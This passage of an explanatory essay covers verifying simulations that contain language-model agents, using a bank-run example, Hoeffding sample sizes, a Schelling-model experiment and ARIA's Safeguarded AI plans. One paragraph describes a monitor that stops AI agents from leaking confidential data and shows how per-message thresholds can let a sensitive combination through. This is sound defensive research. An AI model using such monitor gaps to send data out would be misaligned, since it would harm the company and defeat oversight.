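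But depositors in a panic do not decide independently, because they read the same news and watch each other. In the worst case, a randomly chosen group of 31 depositors withdraws on 65% of days, and nobody withdraws on the other days. Each depositor still has a 20% chance of withdrawing (0.65 × 0.31), but the bank now runs out of cash on 65% of days instead of 0.6%. To tell which figure is closer to the truth, the modeller needs evidence about how depositors' decisions are connected, because evidence about individual depositors, however good, fits both.

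*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates worst cases of this kind automatically. The system monitors AI agents, for example to stop them from sending confidential data outside a company. In one example, an agent tries to send a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives one a 45% chance of being sensitive and the other 25%. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50% would let both through, but the chance that at least one is sensitive is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The exact calculation quickly becomes too large, so the system uses an approximation that may overstate the risk but never understates it.

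The probabilities in this calculation can come from trials. If a component doesn't fail once in 300 independent trials, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. A modeller could find limits for a depositor's behaviour in the same way, but would need trials with real depositors, because trials of a simulated depositor would only measure the language model.

Finally, the modeller can use a language model to search for bad cases, but not in the proof itself. The model might generate a rumour that leads 40 depositors to withdraw, and people who know banking could judge whether the story is plausible. If it is, the assumption of 25 is in doubt. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation contains a similar case, in which First Republic lost 40% of its deposits. An implausible suggestion wastes a few minutes but can't make a false statement look proved. This is probably the safest use of simulated people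 in verification, but it gives no guarantee by itself, because a search that finds nothing may have missed the dangerous case.

### Estimating a probability by running the model many times

If the language model has to stay in the simulation, the modeller can still use statistical model checking, which runs the simulation many times and estimates how often the property holds, with a stated margin of error and confidence level. The software only has to restart the simulation, advance it one step at a time and read the result, so it doesn't need access to the simulation's internals.

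Suppose the bank fails with probability p in each run, and it fails in a share p̂ of n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Let δ be the chance of error that the modeller is willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives the number of runs:

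n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of ±0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. A larger language model or more simulated people would make each run slower but would not change the number of runs needed. Both the model and the number of people would be too large for a verifier that works through the network.

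### A Schelling model with one language-model agent

*Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) tries this on Schelling's model of housing. Its version has a 20-by-20 grid with about 80% of the cells occupied, and roughly a fifth of the agents belong to the minority group. An agent is happy if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group, and an unhappy agent moves to a random empty cell.

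The researchers changed one agent so that it receives a sentence from each neighbour instead of looking up the neighbour's group, as ordinary agents do. The sentence is either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". In its prompt, the agent belongs to the blue or red team and likes only that colour. For each neighbour, the language model has to call one of two small programs, which add one to the count of either similar or different neighbours. The original rules then decide whether the agent is happy and whether it moves.

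Before running the whole simulation, Blando and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each test three times per team with the temperature set to zero:

| Message | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 and 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes blue, does not like red | Red team got stuck | Correct | Correct |
| The sky is beautiful, the fire is not | Red team wrong | Red team wrong | Correct |
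| The sky is beautiful | Both teams wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Sentences from three neighbours | Red team counted only two | Both teams got stuck | Correct |

The smaller models failed at a task that ordinary code can do in one line. If a model gets stuck during a simulation, the run never finishes. The researchers recommended the 4-billion-parameter model for the full simulation because it passed every test and was faster than the largest model.

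They then used the program MultiVeStA to estimate the share of happy agents at each of 60 steps. They asked for 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.1, and 20 runs of each version were enough. In both versions, the share rose from about 0.65 to about 1, and statistical tests found no difference between them at any step. The original version took about 2 seconds in total. The version with one language-model agent took 8,917 seconds (almost two and a half hours) because it called the language model 1,220 times at about 7.3 seconds per call.

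Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model did not change the dynamics, but their experiment could hardly have detected a change. The grid holds about 320 agents, so even if the one language-model agent had been wrongly unhappy in every run, the share of happy agents would have fallen by only about 0.003. The confidence intervals were up to 0.1 wide. As a first, controlled test, the researchers also deliberately chose a setting in which the agent's task had a correct answer, the one given by the original rule, but no such rule exists for a simulated depositor.

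Hoeffding's formula would have required 738 runs for the same margin, because it makes no assumption about how much the runs vary. MultiVeStA needed only 20 because it measured the variation between runs, which was very small. This saves a lot of time when the aim is to estimate an average, but it is risky when the aim is to rule out a rare disaster, since 20 runs have an 82% chance of missing an event that occurs in 1% of runs.

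Each run with the language model took about 446 seconds, so 18,445 runs would take some 95 days on the same machine. If all 320 agents used the language model, the runs would take over 80 years. Using many machines at once or a faster model would shorten this. The modeller could also test a weaker claim, which takes fewer runs. To show with 95% confidence that the bank fails in fewer than 1% of runs, 299 runs without a failure are enough, and at Blando's speed they would take about a day and a half. Showing that it fails in fewer than 0.1% would take 2,995 runs without a failure, or over two weeks.

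A modeller can also save time by replacing the language model with a fitted equation, as *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* did for Dewberry Hollow. The runs then take seconds, but the guarantee applies to the equation, so the modeller has to show separately that the equation behaves like the language model.

### How errors about people accumulate

All of these guarantees apply only to the formal model. A bank that fails in exactly 2% of simulations may fail far more often in reality if the simulated depositors are calmer than real ones. Running more simulations would make the estimate of the model's failure rate more precise but would not correct this error.

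Dalrymple's formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, shows how quickly this matters. Here ε is the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, not the margin of error from the last calculation. Suppose someone has proved that a property holds for 60 steps, the length of Blando's runs, and there is a 1% chance of model error at each step. Then

(1 − 0.01)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even a flawless proof would justify only 55% confidence that the property will hold in the real world. This figure assumes that each of the 60 steps has a 1% chance of error regardless of how the earlier steps went. If the modeller knows only each step's overall 1% chance of error, the guaranteed minimum falls to 1 − 60 × 0.01, or 40%. The true probability may be much higher in both cases, because many errors would not stop the property from holding.

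Justifying 95% confidence after 60 steps would require a chance of error per step below about 1 in 1,170. Demonstrating that from data, again with 95% confidence, would take around 3,500 observed steps without an error.

For simulated people, ε can be read as total variation distance, the smallest possible share of choices on which simulated and real people disagree. On Pew's abortion question, this distance was 0.21 for Claude Opus 4.6. At that distance, the guaranteed chance that a simulated person makes the same choice as a real one 60 times in a row is less than one in a million. A distance of 0.01 would be excellent by the standards of any survey comparison so far. Even so, if 100 simulated depositors decided independently, there would be a 63% chance that at least one acts differently from the real person it simulates in the first round.

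What happens to the bank depends on how many depositors withdraw, not on which ones. If the simulation wrongly predicts that one depositor will withdraw and that another will not, the total is still correct. This is a strong reason to base a proof on a coarse assumption, such as "at most 25 withdraw", which can be true even if the simulation is wrong about nearly every individual. Correcting the simulation with human data can also reduce the error, but only for situations in which researchers have observed real people.

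### ARIA's plans for neural components and uncertainty

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, supports work on such guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA first planned to develop specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA dropped that part because commercial models were improving faster than expected, and Dalrymple, then the programme's director, thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities.

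*Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis that the current director, Ammann, published in May 2026, sets out the new plan. The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. One aim is a common language for formal models that can combine equations, random events, nondeterministic choices and neural networks. Ammann expects neural networks to be more of a practical problem than a conceptual one. A network is a continuous function, which the language can already express, but the software must store and analyse it efficiently.

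The thesis proposes neural certificates for systems that are too complicated to prove safe directly. A certificate is a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. The classic example is a quantity that can only fall, such as the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Because the energy never rises, we know without calculating the pendulum's path that it will never swing higher than it started. Nobody could write down such a quantity by hand for a power grid with a neural controller, but a neural network might learn one. A small, trusted program would then check it, which is much easier than finding it.

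A certificate for the bank might be a measure of panic that falls in every round. Checking it would still require a description of what the depositors could do each time. That description could come from bounds on the language model, which nobody can yet calculate, or from a stated set of behaviours.

The thesis is more directly useful on uncertainty, where it calls for models that can represent both Bayesian uncertainty, in which every possibility has a probability, and Knightian uncertainty, in which no probability is justified. It also aims to extend verification to imprecise probabilities, such as "at most 20%". A modeller could then give a probability for a late cash delivery, a range for each depositor's chance of withdrawing, and no probability for a rumour nobody has thought of.

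Ammann is cautious about scientific models, including those of epidemics and whole economies. The thesis suggests that verification of these models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. For example, a verifier could show that a model uses the same household income to calculate taxes and spending, but not that its households spend like real ones. The thesis has no separate plan for modelling human behaviour, and the programme, due to end in 2027, is concentrating on cybersecurity first.

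### When the language model changes

A guarantee obtained with a language model applies only to the version the modeller used. Seshia and colleagues point out that verification must either allow in advance for changes in a learned component or continue step by step as it changes. After an update, the bounds on a network's output may no longer hold, and 18,445 runs with the old version are not evidence about the new one. Updates can be hard to notice, such as the ChatGPT update between two of Bisbee's runs.

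Blando's group avoided this by running a downloaded model on their own computer, partly because an outside service might change. Anyone who needs a lasting guarantee should probably do the same, even if the best hosted models are more capable. Ammann's thesis also describes plans for tools that check additions to a formal model without rechecking all of it. These could reduce the work an update causes, but the modeller would still have to redo every result that depended on the old language model.

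If the evidence that at most 25 depositors withdraw came from people, any update to the language model would not undermine that assumption. The assumption can still go out of date. Depositors who once had to queue at a branch can now empty an account from their phones, so a limit based on older bank runs may be too low.
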